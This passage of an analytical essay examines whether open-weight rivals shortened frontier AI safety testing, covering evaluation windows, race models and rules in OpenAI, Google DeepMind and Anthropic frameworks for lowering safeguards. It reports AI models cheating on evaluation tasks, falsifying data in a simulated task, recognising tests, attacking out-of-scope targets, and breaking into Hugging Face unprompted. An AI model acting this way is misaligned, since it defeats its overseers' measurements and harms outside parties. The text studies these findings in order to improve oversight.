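When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, follow-up checks for cheating lowered its estimate of the model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 attempts as possible cheating. METR's staff read those 27, confirmed 14, and counted the 14 as failures.

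METR's staff also read failed attempts and found seven faulty tasks. Leaving these out raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. Neither correction changed METR's conclusion, because the estimate's uncertainty range already ran from 75 minutes to almost six hours. But with a more dangerous model, an error of that size could change whether a score crosses a threshold, and an evaluator with only three days might have to skip such checks.

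Limits on tokens per minute can slow testing enough to take up much of a short evaluation window. METR let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to 32 million tokens per attempt, although tokens beyond the first 5 million helped little. At a hypothetical limit of 2 million tokens a minute, 385 attempts would take about 16 hours at 5 million tokens each and more than four days at 32 million. If the developer reports a bug near the end, as OpenAI did in this evaluation, the evaluator may not have time to start again.

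New tests take longer than reruns of old ones. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February, and Apollo has indicated that it had less time to test than those dates suggest. It expected the experiments to take significant time to develop, so it decided not to give a formal assessment. This was probably more useful than a hurried report that found no problems, which could have falsely reassured readers.

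Apollo reported on GPT-6 Astra in September after three days of testing. For two of those days, it had fast access to a version that showed its reasoning. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the second-highest reasoning setting, 41% of Astra's samples mentioned that it was being tested, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo concluded that, because of this awareness and the limited testing time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of good or bad alignment.

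Apollo ran that one task at least 30,000 times, including control runs, so it had enough data on the task, but it presumably lacked the time to design and check tests that Astra would not recognise.

When OpenAI launched Astra, UK AISI had not completed the tests in which the model acts as an agent, and it had had limited time to study whether overseers could detect misbehaviour by monitoring the model. In separate simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

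Astra might have attacked those targets only because it realised they were simulated, which would make the result much less worrying. UK AISI was still testing this when OpenAI published the system card, and Astra launched without an answer. OpenAI had rated Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyberattack capability, the level in its framework that calls for safeguards even when only its own staff use the model. It launched Astra with stronger safeguards than before.

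### What more days would not fix

METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol came mainly from the model's behaviour. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of its time horizon therefore depended on how it treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
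|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can measure |

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. Its access was good in other respects, since it had the final checkpoint, the model's raw reasoning and a version without the usual safeguards. More days might have let METR repair some tasks, but it also needed harder tasks and better ways to prevent cheating.

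Harder tests can be expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal would have to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for information about each flaw, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy it.

The kind of access matters as much as its length. Charnock and colleagues distinguish how deeply an evaluator can examine the model, how much the developer discloses about it and how long the evaluator has. Evaluators with black-box access can only send requests and read the output, while those with white-box access can also study the model's internal workings and train it further.

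METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its evaluation of GPT-5 as a big step forward because METR could review the model's reasoning and OpenAI had answered a checklist of questions about it. Reviewing the reasoning uncovered many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Testers could well learn more in one week with such access than in two weeks without it.

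Some evaluators think the period just before launch is the wrong time to test. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that a capable model with bad aims could already do harm during training or internal tests. Axios quoted the remark a week after OpenAI's models, acting on their own during a safety test, had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. A longer testing window before launch would not have prevented the break-in, but it would still help with dangers from customers, such as people seeking help with a cyberattack.

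### The standard of 20 business days

Chen quotes the European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as stating that "at least 20 business days is appropriate" for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum conditions for external evaluations, describes at least 20 business days as often necessary for evaluating substantially novel systems.

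Among the models since GPT-4o with published figures, only GPT-5 comes close to the standard of 20 business days, or four calendar weeks. METR got its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, after 17 weekdays. If it kept its access until the day before launch, it had exactly 20. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, 15% of the standard, and Apollo had no more than three with GPT-6 Astra.

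These comparisons don't by themselves show that a developer broke a rule. The Code's wording allows exceptions, and AEF-1 applies its figure to substantially new systems. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the most basic form of access may be enough for a minor update. An evaluator can also prepare before it receives the model, and several evaluators can work at once.

However, GPT-6 Astra is hard to excuse as a minor update because it has a new cyber rating. Although evaluators can prepare standard tests in advance, they can't prepare for behaviour they haven't seen yet. A four-week window should allow the kind of experiments that Apollo lacked time to develop for Opus 4.6.

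Charnock and colleagues write that longer evaluations let evaluators design their own methods, repeat tests and correct faults. Longer evaluations also take more of developers' staff time, and developers may have to change their launch schedules. The launch need not be delayed by the full length of the evaluation, because the developer can finish its own tests and safeguards during the same weeks. If evaluators get an early checkpoint for most of the period and the final one for the last week, they can build their tests on the early checkpoint and confirm the results on the final one.

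Outside testers have little power to insist on more time. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes early checkpoints, payment, non-disclosure agreements and OpenAI's right to approve what testers publish, but it does not promise a minimum number of days for testing. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". He sees the short testing windows as one result.

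METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on developers for access. As with the gpt-oss review, OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR warns readers not to treat such an evaluation as formal oversight.

Open-weight developers often give outside evaluators no time to test a model before release. METR says the companies were not involved in its tests of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and a later group of DeepSeek and Qwen models. Its R1 report came out on 5 March 2025, 44 days after DeepSeek published the weights. METR could take as long as it liked over the tests, but the results came too late to affect the decision to release the model.

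### Late and missing safety reports

A developer can test a model properly and still publish the results too late for customers to consider them. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, in mid-April. Google explained the delay by saying that the release was experimental. But people were already using the model, and calling it experimental did not reduce the harm they could do with it.

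OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card and said it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day. That is a reasonable ground for a shorter report, because a model below the frontier is unlikely to create a danger that stronger models have not already created. But such a model can still have weaker safeguards than its predecessors, and outsiders can't tell without published tests. The exemption also doesn't explain why OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro.

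A company that publishes its safety report late may have finished the tests on time and been slow to write them up, and the work may be incomplete even when the report appears on launch day. OpenAI added a section on o3's chain of thought to the model's system card on 24 April 2025, eight days after launch. It published the GPT-6 Astra card on time, but six days later it expanded its account of the limitations of the alignment tests and withdrew a comparison chart that had caused confusion. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health test after finding a mistake in the setup. People who relied on the card in the first weeks therefore had a less accurate version.

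METR now publishes its reports sooner after a model's launch. Its report on GPT-4o came out 86 days after launch, and its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 39 days after. (Most of the work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet took a single week, so the delay is a poor guide to how long the tests lasted.) Its next five reports on models it tested in partnership with developers, starting on 16 April 2025, all came out on the day the developer launched or announced the model. They covered o3 and o4-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

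## Whether open competition shortened safety testing

Outside testers had months with GPT-4 and now often have days. Some people blame free open-weight models for this. Their argument has four premises:

1. Open releases put closed developers under more competitive pressure.
2. The pressure led closed developers to launch models earlier.
3. They found the time by testing less.
4. Testing less made the tests worse.

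The argument holds only if all four premises are true. If each has a 70% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is only 24% (0.7⁴). There is good evidence that open releases added pressure, and fairly good evidence that short tests miss problems. The evidence that the pressure affected launch dates and test schedules is much weaker.

### Pressure and launch dates

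The best evidence of competitive pressure is Altman's statement, after DeepSeek released R1, that OpenAI would have a smaller lead than in previous years. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes open and closed models as advancing "in a tight loop" in 2025. OpenAI and DeepSeek announced comparable models, OpenAI and Anthropic then released much stronger closed ones, and DeepSeek nearly caught up again with an update to R1.

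When a closed developer has a short lead over open models, each extra week of safety testing uses up a larger share of that lead. Suppose an open model will catch up 13 weeks after a closed model is ready, which is roughly the current lag. One more week of testing would then take away 8% of the closed developer's time without a free rival, compared with 2% if the lead were a year. This assumes that the open model's release date is fixed. If the open model's developer needs the closed model's answers for training, it can't start until the closed model launches. An extra week of testing then delays both models by a week, and the closed developer still gets its 13 weeks.

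Another possibility is that the pressure affected product decisions rather than safety testing. OpenAI's best-documented reactions to DeepSeek concerned what free users got and how much of a model's reasoning they could see, both of which a company can change without changing its test schedule.

There is little evidence that open releases moved launch dates. After R1 appeared, Altman promised to bring releases forward, but o3-mini came out when he had already said it would, and the full o3 came out late. No public record shows that a closed developer launched a model earlier than planned because of an open one.

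Safety testing can shrink even if no company launches early. If training overruns and a company keeps its launch date, it has less time to test. Complaints from o3's testers suggest that even a late launch can leave too little time.

### METR's access before and after R1

METR, an outside evaluator, mostly had more time with the models that OpenAI launched after R1 than with earlier ones. If R1 had made OpenAI cut testing, METR should have had less. According to Chen, METR received o1-mini on 28 August 2024 and o1-preview on 3 September, and finished with both on 9 September, so it had 12 days with o1-mini and 6 with o1-preview. After R1, it had 7 days with GPT-4.5, 15 days or three weeks with o3, three weeks with GPT-5 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The average was 9 days before R1 and 14 to 16 days after it.

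GPT-4.5 best fits the argument that open competition shortened safety testing. OpenAI launched it 38 days after R1, when the pressure was presumably strongest, and METR got a checkpoint of the model only seven days before the launch. That was less time than METR had with o1-mini, but one day more than it had with o1-preview.

The o1 models are an imperfect baseline because METR tested them about five weeks after Llama 3.1 came out. If Llama had already led OpenAI to rush safety testing, comparing tests before and after R1's release would miss that effect. But Llama posed little competitive threat to OpenAI at that point. Epoch AI's *o1-preview* puts the model at 134 ECI points, against 128 for Llama 3.1, and at 82% on a set of hard mathematics problems on which Llama scored 50%.

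Testing time did fall over a longer period. GPT-4's testers had six months, while METR had only days in September 2024. That was four months before R1, so R1 can't have caused the drop.

Six figures could not have settled the matter even if they had pointed the other way. Suppose R1 made no difference to testing. There are 15 ways to choose two windows out of six, so the two from before R1 would be the longest by chance one time in 15, or about 7%. That is the strongest evidence of a cut that the order of these figures could give, and it would still miss the usual 5% standard. (Even this is generous, because it counts the two o1 models separately although METR tested them together.)

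The published cases may also be unusual. METR lists nine assessments that covered OpenAI models between March 2023 and September 2026, and Chen gives durations for only five. If companies and evaluators are more willing to disclose long testing periods than embarrassingly short ones, the average for all models is lower than the published average.

### GPT-4o's week of tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, ten weeks before Llama 3.1 and eight months before R1. It was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework, and testers compressed the evaluations into a single week, according to a Washington Post article reprinted by the Sun Journal. Three people told the Post that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that some members of the safety team felt pressured to meet it. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

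A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team defended the tests. He had seen in April that time would be tight, and had agreed on a fallback with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed in the weeks before launch and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results, that the group would have little time. The representative maintained that a week was enough for the tests, but he admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it.

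The week covered only the tests for catastrophic risks, and outside red-teamers had been working on early versions of the model since March. OpenAI was also using the framework on a major model for the first time, so there was no earlier, longer round of the same tests to shorten. Still, the episode is good evidence that OpenAI could rush its tests even with no strong open rival on the market.

None of the people the Post quotes gives a rival's release as the reason for the launch date, though OpenAI might have been anticipating one, since Meta had published early scores for its largest Llama model in April 2024. Rushed safety testing at OpenAI also seems to predate those scores. William Saunders, a research engineer who left the company in February 2024, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

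OpenAI told the Post that it would allow more time for testing in future. METR's longer testing windows in 2025 fit that promise, but testers' complaints in April 2025 suggest that OpenAI did not keep it consistently. Open competition probably did not start the hurried testing at OpenAI, but it may have helped to keep it going.

### The rivals named in April 2025

Summaries of the Financial Times story about those testers differ on whom OpenAI was racing. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites sources as saying that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with competitors like Meta, Google and xAI. City AM names the same three. TechBriefly instead names open-weight models from companies like DeepSeek, and *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* also mentions DeepSeek as a competitor.

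The version with Meta, Google and xAI has better support, because two outlets agree on the names and The Decoder links them to sources. Investing.com's mention of DeepSeek seems to be background the outlet added. TechBriefly's article is probably a retelling of the ZDNET article that Jikguard reposted, since it came out two days after ZDNET's and repeats some of its wording.

Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports that one tester attributed shorter safety testing to "more demand" for the technology, a reason that involves no particular rival. Demand can grow because more people find a product useful, whatever competitors do.

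Meta counts as an open rival here because its most advanced models in the spring of 2025, the Llama 4 series, had open weights. It did not switch to a closed flagship until a year later. The better-supported list therefore contains one open developer and two mainly closed ones. But Llama 4 fell short of expectations, as Özcan and colleagues note, so it probably worried OpenAI less than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released in March. Meta also published no assessment of Llama 4 against its own safety framework. OpenAI was therefore competing with a company that had shown the public little safety testing, which could have made OpenAI's own tests look like an unnecessary disadvantage.

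The claim that open releases shortened OpenAI's testing rates as "inferred by commentators" on the scale used for launches and prices. The large fall in testing time came before R1, and no insider is on record blaming a particular open release.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how competition could lead developers to neglect safety. In it, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much it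 minds losing.

In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and it would now win with a riskier AI, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

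*s* = μ/(*en*)

If this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. Extra competitors make every team less careful, because a team that will probably lose anyway gives up little by making its own victory more dangerous.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level, *s*, depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety level to *s* − Δ. This benefits the runner-up if *s* − Δ is more than *s*(1 − *e*), the value to it of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e* without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it.

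The table gives the chance of disaster when μ and *e* are both 1.

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Nobody has measured μ or *e* for AI companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams instead makes a disaster less likely. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

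AI companies can test one another's public models, so the version with known capabilities seems closest to reality. In that version, an open rival makes the leader less careful only if the rival is in second place. Kimi K3 trailed models from both Anthropic and OpenAI at its launch, so it would not have affected how careful the leader was. Llama 3.1 might have made the leader less careful, because it ranked second in Epoch AI's records when it came out.

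Several of the model's assumptions fit this case badly. It assumes one race with one winner, but AI companies launch models every few months, and the losers keep selling theirs. A company that loses a week on one model can make it up on the next.

The model also treats a disaster as equally bad for every team, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes. But if a chatbot has a flaw that a longer test would have caught, its developer is likely to lose more customers than its rivals do. A later model, in *To regulate or not* (2019), is more realistic on both counts. Its race takes many rounds, and a developer that ignores safety moves faster but risks a setback that only it suffers. The risk rises with the share of rounds in which it ignored safety, so developers have a selfish reason to be careful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that liability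 and the benefits of reliable systems can keep competition from reducing safety.

In the race model, safety is a property of the AI itself, whereas developers use testing mostly to learn how safe their AI is. A company can test a dangerous AI for a month and still launch it, or test a harmless one for only three days.

The model also treats an open developer as one more team, although publishing weights lets every other team use them. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that adding laboratories makes each one race harder, but that complete openness would have the opposite effect. If every laboratory published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose jointly. In an illustrative calibration with three laboratories, going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists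 in every field takes 18 months if they race and 69 months at the joint pace.

Real open releases are far from that ideal, as Gan acknowledges. They come with a delay, and laboratories keep some of their research private. DeepSeek and Moonshot therefore add competition without removing the leaders' reward for staying ahead. Gan's calculation also holds safety effort constant and varies only the speed of research, so it doesn't predict how long developers will test their models.

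### A race between volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) simulated an AI race as a game. More than 300 participants played in pairs, choosing safe or unsafe development in every round. An unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps, compared with one step for a safe choice, and brought a larger immediate reward. It also raised the risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

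The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high (e^0.607) after an opponent's unsafe choice. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those ahead, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

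If companies behave the same way, OpenAI would be more inclined to cut corners after falling behind Google than when an open model comes within a few months of it. That is a big assumption, since volunteers in a short game have no engineers, customers or lawyers. Each player also had only one opponent, so the experiment can't show what happens when another competitor joins. Fernández Domingos and Han themselves describe the direct empirical evidence on such races as limited.

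### Other reasons for shorter tests

Closed rivals could have produced the same pressure. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2, Kahn described the company as under increasing pressure from Google and Anthropic, both closed developers.

Frequent launches also leave less room for long tests. If a company launched a model every month and tested each for six months, it would have six models in testing at any time, and each would be out of date before customers could use it. Smaller updates need fewer new tests because earlier results are still useful. METR's published testing windows for OpenAI's 2025 models add up to about 60 days, so total outside testing was not negligible, but OpenAI spread it over several launches.

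Open models may, however, be one reason closed developers launch so often. If so, an analysis that compared only companies with the same launch frequency would remove part of the effect it was meant to measure.

Evaluators have limited staff as well. METR published six evaluation reports between 31 January and 16 April 2025, two of them on DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Open releases could therefore reduce the testing of closed models by keeping evaluators busy, even if no developer hurried. This is only a possibility, since METR could have tested the DeepSeek models while it had no closed model to work on.

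### Whether faster tests are worse tests

OpenAI responded to the April 2025 story by saying it had become more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The Decoder reports that OpenAI credited automated tests and said the checkpoints it gave to testers were nearly identical to the final models. A former technical employee called using such checkpoints bad practice.

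The efficiency argument has some merit. A computer can run thousands of standard questions overnight, and rehearsals like those for GPT-4o reduce the time testers spend on setup. In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning. But some limits on testing have little to do with time. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly exploit loopholes in tests. An extra week with a faulty test would mostly produce more faulty results.

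Faster testing helps least with finding dangers that nobody has thought of yet. GPT-4's testers found some of its concerning capabilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly. That is about 40 working days, so a team with five days would have to search eight times as fast to get equally far. Automation can easily speed up known tests that much, but someone still has to think of a new kind of misuse, try it and understand the result. Similarly, METR ran out of time with o1-preview before it could put an upper limit on what the model could do.

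OpenAI also seems to have dropped or postponed tests of how customised versions of its models could be misused, for example to develop biological weapons. OpenAI had committed to these tests, which require special data, further training and outside experts, and efficiency does not explain their absence. According to The Decoder's summary, by April 2025 it had run them only on older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini included such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models.

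Four months later, open competition led to more safety testing. OpenAI ran one of its most demanding tests, the malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss, because it was about to publish the model's weights, which it probably would not have done without open rivals.

Short tests may still have led to the right decisions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found that o3 and o4-mini did not reach the "High" threshold in any of the three categories it tracks, and there is no public evidence that a longer test would have changed that finding. But a developer that skips a test doesn't get the results that could show the test was needed. Shorter testing probably has little effect on how well a developer measures known dangers but considerably reduces its chance of finding new ones.

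### Data that would identify the effect

The most useful missing fact is how long each developer had planned to test. For every model, a researcher would need the date training ended, the dates each tester gained and lost access to each checkpoint, and the launch date planned when testing began, along with every later change to that date and the reason staff gave at the time. An internal message showing that a developer moved a launch because of a named open model would be stronger evidence than any number of coincidences in timing.

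With planned and actual testing dates, a researcher could compare models that were in testing when a strong open rival appeared with models that were not. If developers planned 15 days of testing for both groups but spent 10 on the first and 13 on the second, general haste would explain two of the first group's five lost days and the open releases the other three. Surprise open releases would give the clearest comparison, because a company that sees a rival coming may plan less testing from the start. The researcher would also have to account for closed releases in the same weeks.

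The comparison would need many more launches than anyone has disclosed. METR's six windows for OpenAI models have a standard deviation σ of about 5.5 days, counting o3's window as 15 days. A researcher needs about 16(σ/*d*)² launches in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* days at the 5% significance level. Detecting a cut of five days would therefore take about 20 launches per group, and detecting a cut of three days would take more than 50. Knowing the planned dates would reduce the number of launches needed, because those dates would account for much of the ordinary variation between models.

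No single developer launches enough major models for this, so several would have to share their records. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord does not address how fast they develop AI. Auditors could ask for the testing dates without limiting the pace of development.

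## Rules that let a developer lower safeguards when a rival has none

Competition can weaken a developer's safety work even if it doesn't shorten testing. After testing a model, the developer uses its safety framework to decide how strong the safeguards must be. OpenAI's framework has an adjustment clause that lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival has an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have no identical rule, but both also take rivals into account.

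### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI announced the clause on 15 April 2025 in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The full conditions are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* itself:

1. Another frontier developer has developed or released a system with "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's.
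2. OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this.
3. OpenAI judges that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
5. OpenAI keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Even if all five conditions hold, OpenAI does not have to lower its safeguards. It can lower them only in the area concerned, so a rival's cyberattack model would not justify weaker protection in biology. The clause also does not reduce testing, because OpenAI still has to find out whether its own model reaches "High".

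OpenAI can also take rivals into account less visibly, without invoking the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what safeguards other companies apply. OpenAI does not attach the clause's conditions to this step, so the group could accept weaker safeguards for a new model because of a rival. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major launches, but may redact or summarise it.

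Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Other critics found the ordinary standard so loose that OpenAI would hardly need an exception. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI never states how sure it must be that its safeguards work. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) bases the conclusion in its title on an analysis of which actions the framework requires and which it only allows.

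The April 2025 version still appears to be in force. In it, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached "Critical". In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework, after one of its models broke into Hugging Face and early tests of Astra pointed to "Critical" cyber capability (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)). But it confirmed Astra's rating on 1 September under the existing framework. Four weeks later it was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

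OpenAI published its clause on lowering safeguards 85 days after DeepSeek released R1, but the clause names no rival. The only evidence that open models prompted it is therefore the timing.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows a model that reaches a dangerous capability level to launch once its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. When Google judges whether the risk is acceptable, it routinely considers, among other factors, what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If a similar model has few safeguards, Google reasons that its own launch probably adds little risk.

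Google applies the same reasoning to security, meaning protection against theft of the weights. It may accept a lower level than it recommends if its security matches what other companies give similar models, whereas OpenAI's clause requires safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google's provisions on rivals also don't require it to announce that a competitor's model affected the outcome. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI for the newsletter Frontier Risk, found that this version still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

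Anthropic dropped its basic commitment to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did when it rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026. It explains why in the version in force from July, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If one developer paused to add protections while others carried on without them, Anthropic argues, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

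Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the two can differ considerably. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers could not steal or misuse the models. Regardless of competitors, it plans to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the most likely threats. These protections include automatic filters, access controls and security against theft.

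Anthropic may also argue that its models add little to a danger that other companies' models already pose. If it relies on that argument when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish how it compares with its competitors, what the benefits of continuing are, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve the risk report.

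| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| How rivals count | Exception if a rival lacks comparable safeguards | One factor in every misuse assessment | No promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone |
| Limit on lowering protection | Must stay above the rival's | Matching rivals can be enough for security | Must keep its own planned protections |
| Public notice | Required when using the clause | None specific to rivals | Required in a risk report, with redactions |
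| Who decides | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance body | Chief executive and a responsible officer, sometimes with the board and trust |

Anthropic also made two conditional promises about models capable of automating AI research. If it has a clear lead, it will delay such a model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections. Neither promise applies if one careless competitor is close behind, and an open developer a few months behind could be that competitor. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

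The February rewrite is a clear example of a developer citing competition as a reason to change its safety commitments. It is poor evidence of a response to open models, because Anthropic named no release and did not distinguish open developers from closed ones. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* defends the change, arguing that people should judge each revision on its merits and not assume that changing a policy is bad. A promise that a company cannot keep may be worth little, but because Anthropic gave this one up in advance, the public can no longer see whether it would have kept it.

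All three companies judge a model's biological danger against a baseline that newer rivals don't change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written for regulators, measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. For new biological weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with the best models of 2023. A new closed model can therefore cross the threshold no matter how many capable open models exist, and rivals affect only what its developer must do next.

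### The marginal-harm argument

The case for lowering safeguards rests on the harm they prevent in addition to what would happen without them. It has four premises:

1. A dangerous capability is freely available in an open model.
2. People whom a closed model turns away will use the open one instead.
3. The open model will serve them about as well.
4. Safeguards have costs, such as refusing legitimate researchers or using computing power.

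If the first three are true, the closed developer's safeguards redirect attackers without stopping them. If the fourth is also true, the safeguards burden the developer and its honest customers for almost no benefit. That burden can be considerable. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of training and testing uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. Stricter safeguards could even make the world less safe if they also drive customers to an unprotected model.

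The first premise is not enough by itself. Suppose an attacker succeeds with probability *p* using an unprotected closed model and *q* using the open one, and a share *d* of those blocked by the closed model switch to the open one. If the safeguards block everyone, they reduce the chance of success per attacker by

*p* − *dq*

This is zero when the models are equally useful (*q* = *p*) and everyone switches (*d* = 1). But if *p* is 10%, *q* is 6% and *d* is 80%, then 100 attackers would succeed 10 times without the safeguards and 4.8 times with them. The safeguards would prevent more than half the harm, although the open model was free to download. (The numbers are invented, and real safeguards do not block everyone.)

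An open model with similar test scores may still be harder to run or less reliable. It can also be worse at cyberattacks than rivals it nearly matches in other skills, as Kimi K3 was.

Small increases in risk also add up, as Wallace and colleagues warned about successive open releases. OpenAI's clause gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase, so several companies could each lower their safeguards and truthfully say that they added only a little risk.

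Companies could also cite one another to justify lowering safeguards. OpenAI requires its own safeguards to stay stronger than the rival's, which limits this among closed developers. If two companies both followed that rule, neither could go below the other, so they could not take turns lowering their safeguards to nothing. An open model with no lasting safeguards removes that protection, because both companies could compare themselves with it and meet the requirement with even a weak filter.

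The argument fails almost entirely for harm that a model causes by itself. When OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, the break-in was no less harmful because other capable models existed. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) cites OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Google's framework reflects the difference between misuse and harm that a model causes by itself. It counts rivals' models when assessing safeguards against misuse, but leaves them out of the corresponding list for models that might escape human control. OpenAI's clause makes no such distinction, though its condition about overall risk should often lead to the same result.

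Finally, the company that would save money by lowering its safeguards also decides whether the conditions for lowering them are met. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and outside reviewers of gpt-oss could not learn OpenAI's exact thresholds. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Part of that job would be easy when the rival's model has open weights, because an outside evaluator can download it and check what it can do.

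### If an open model became dangerous

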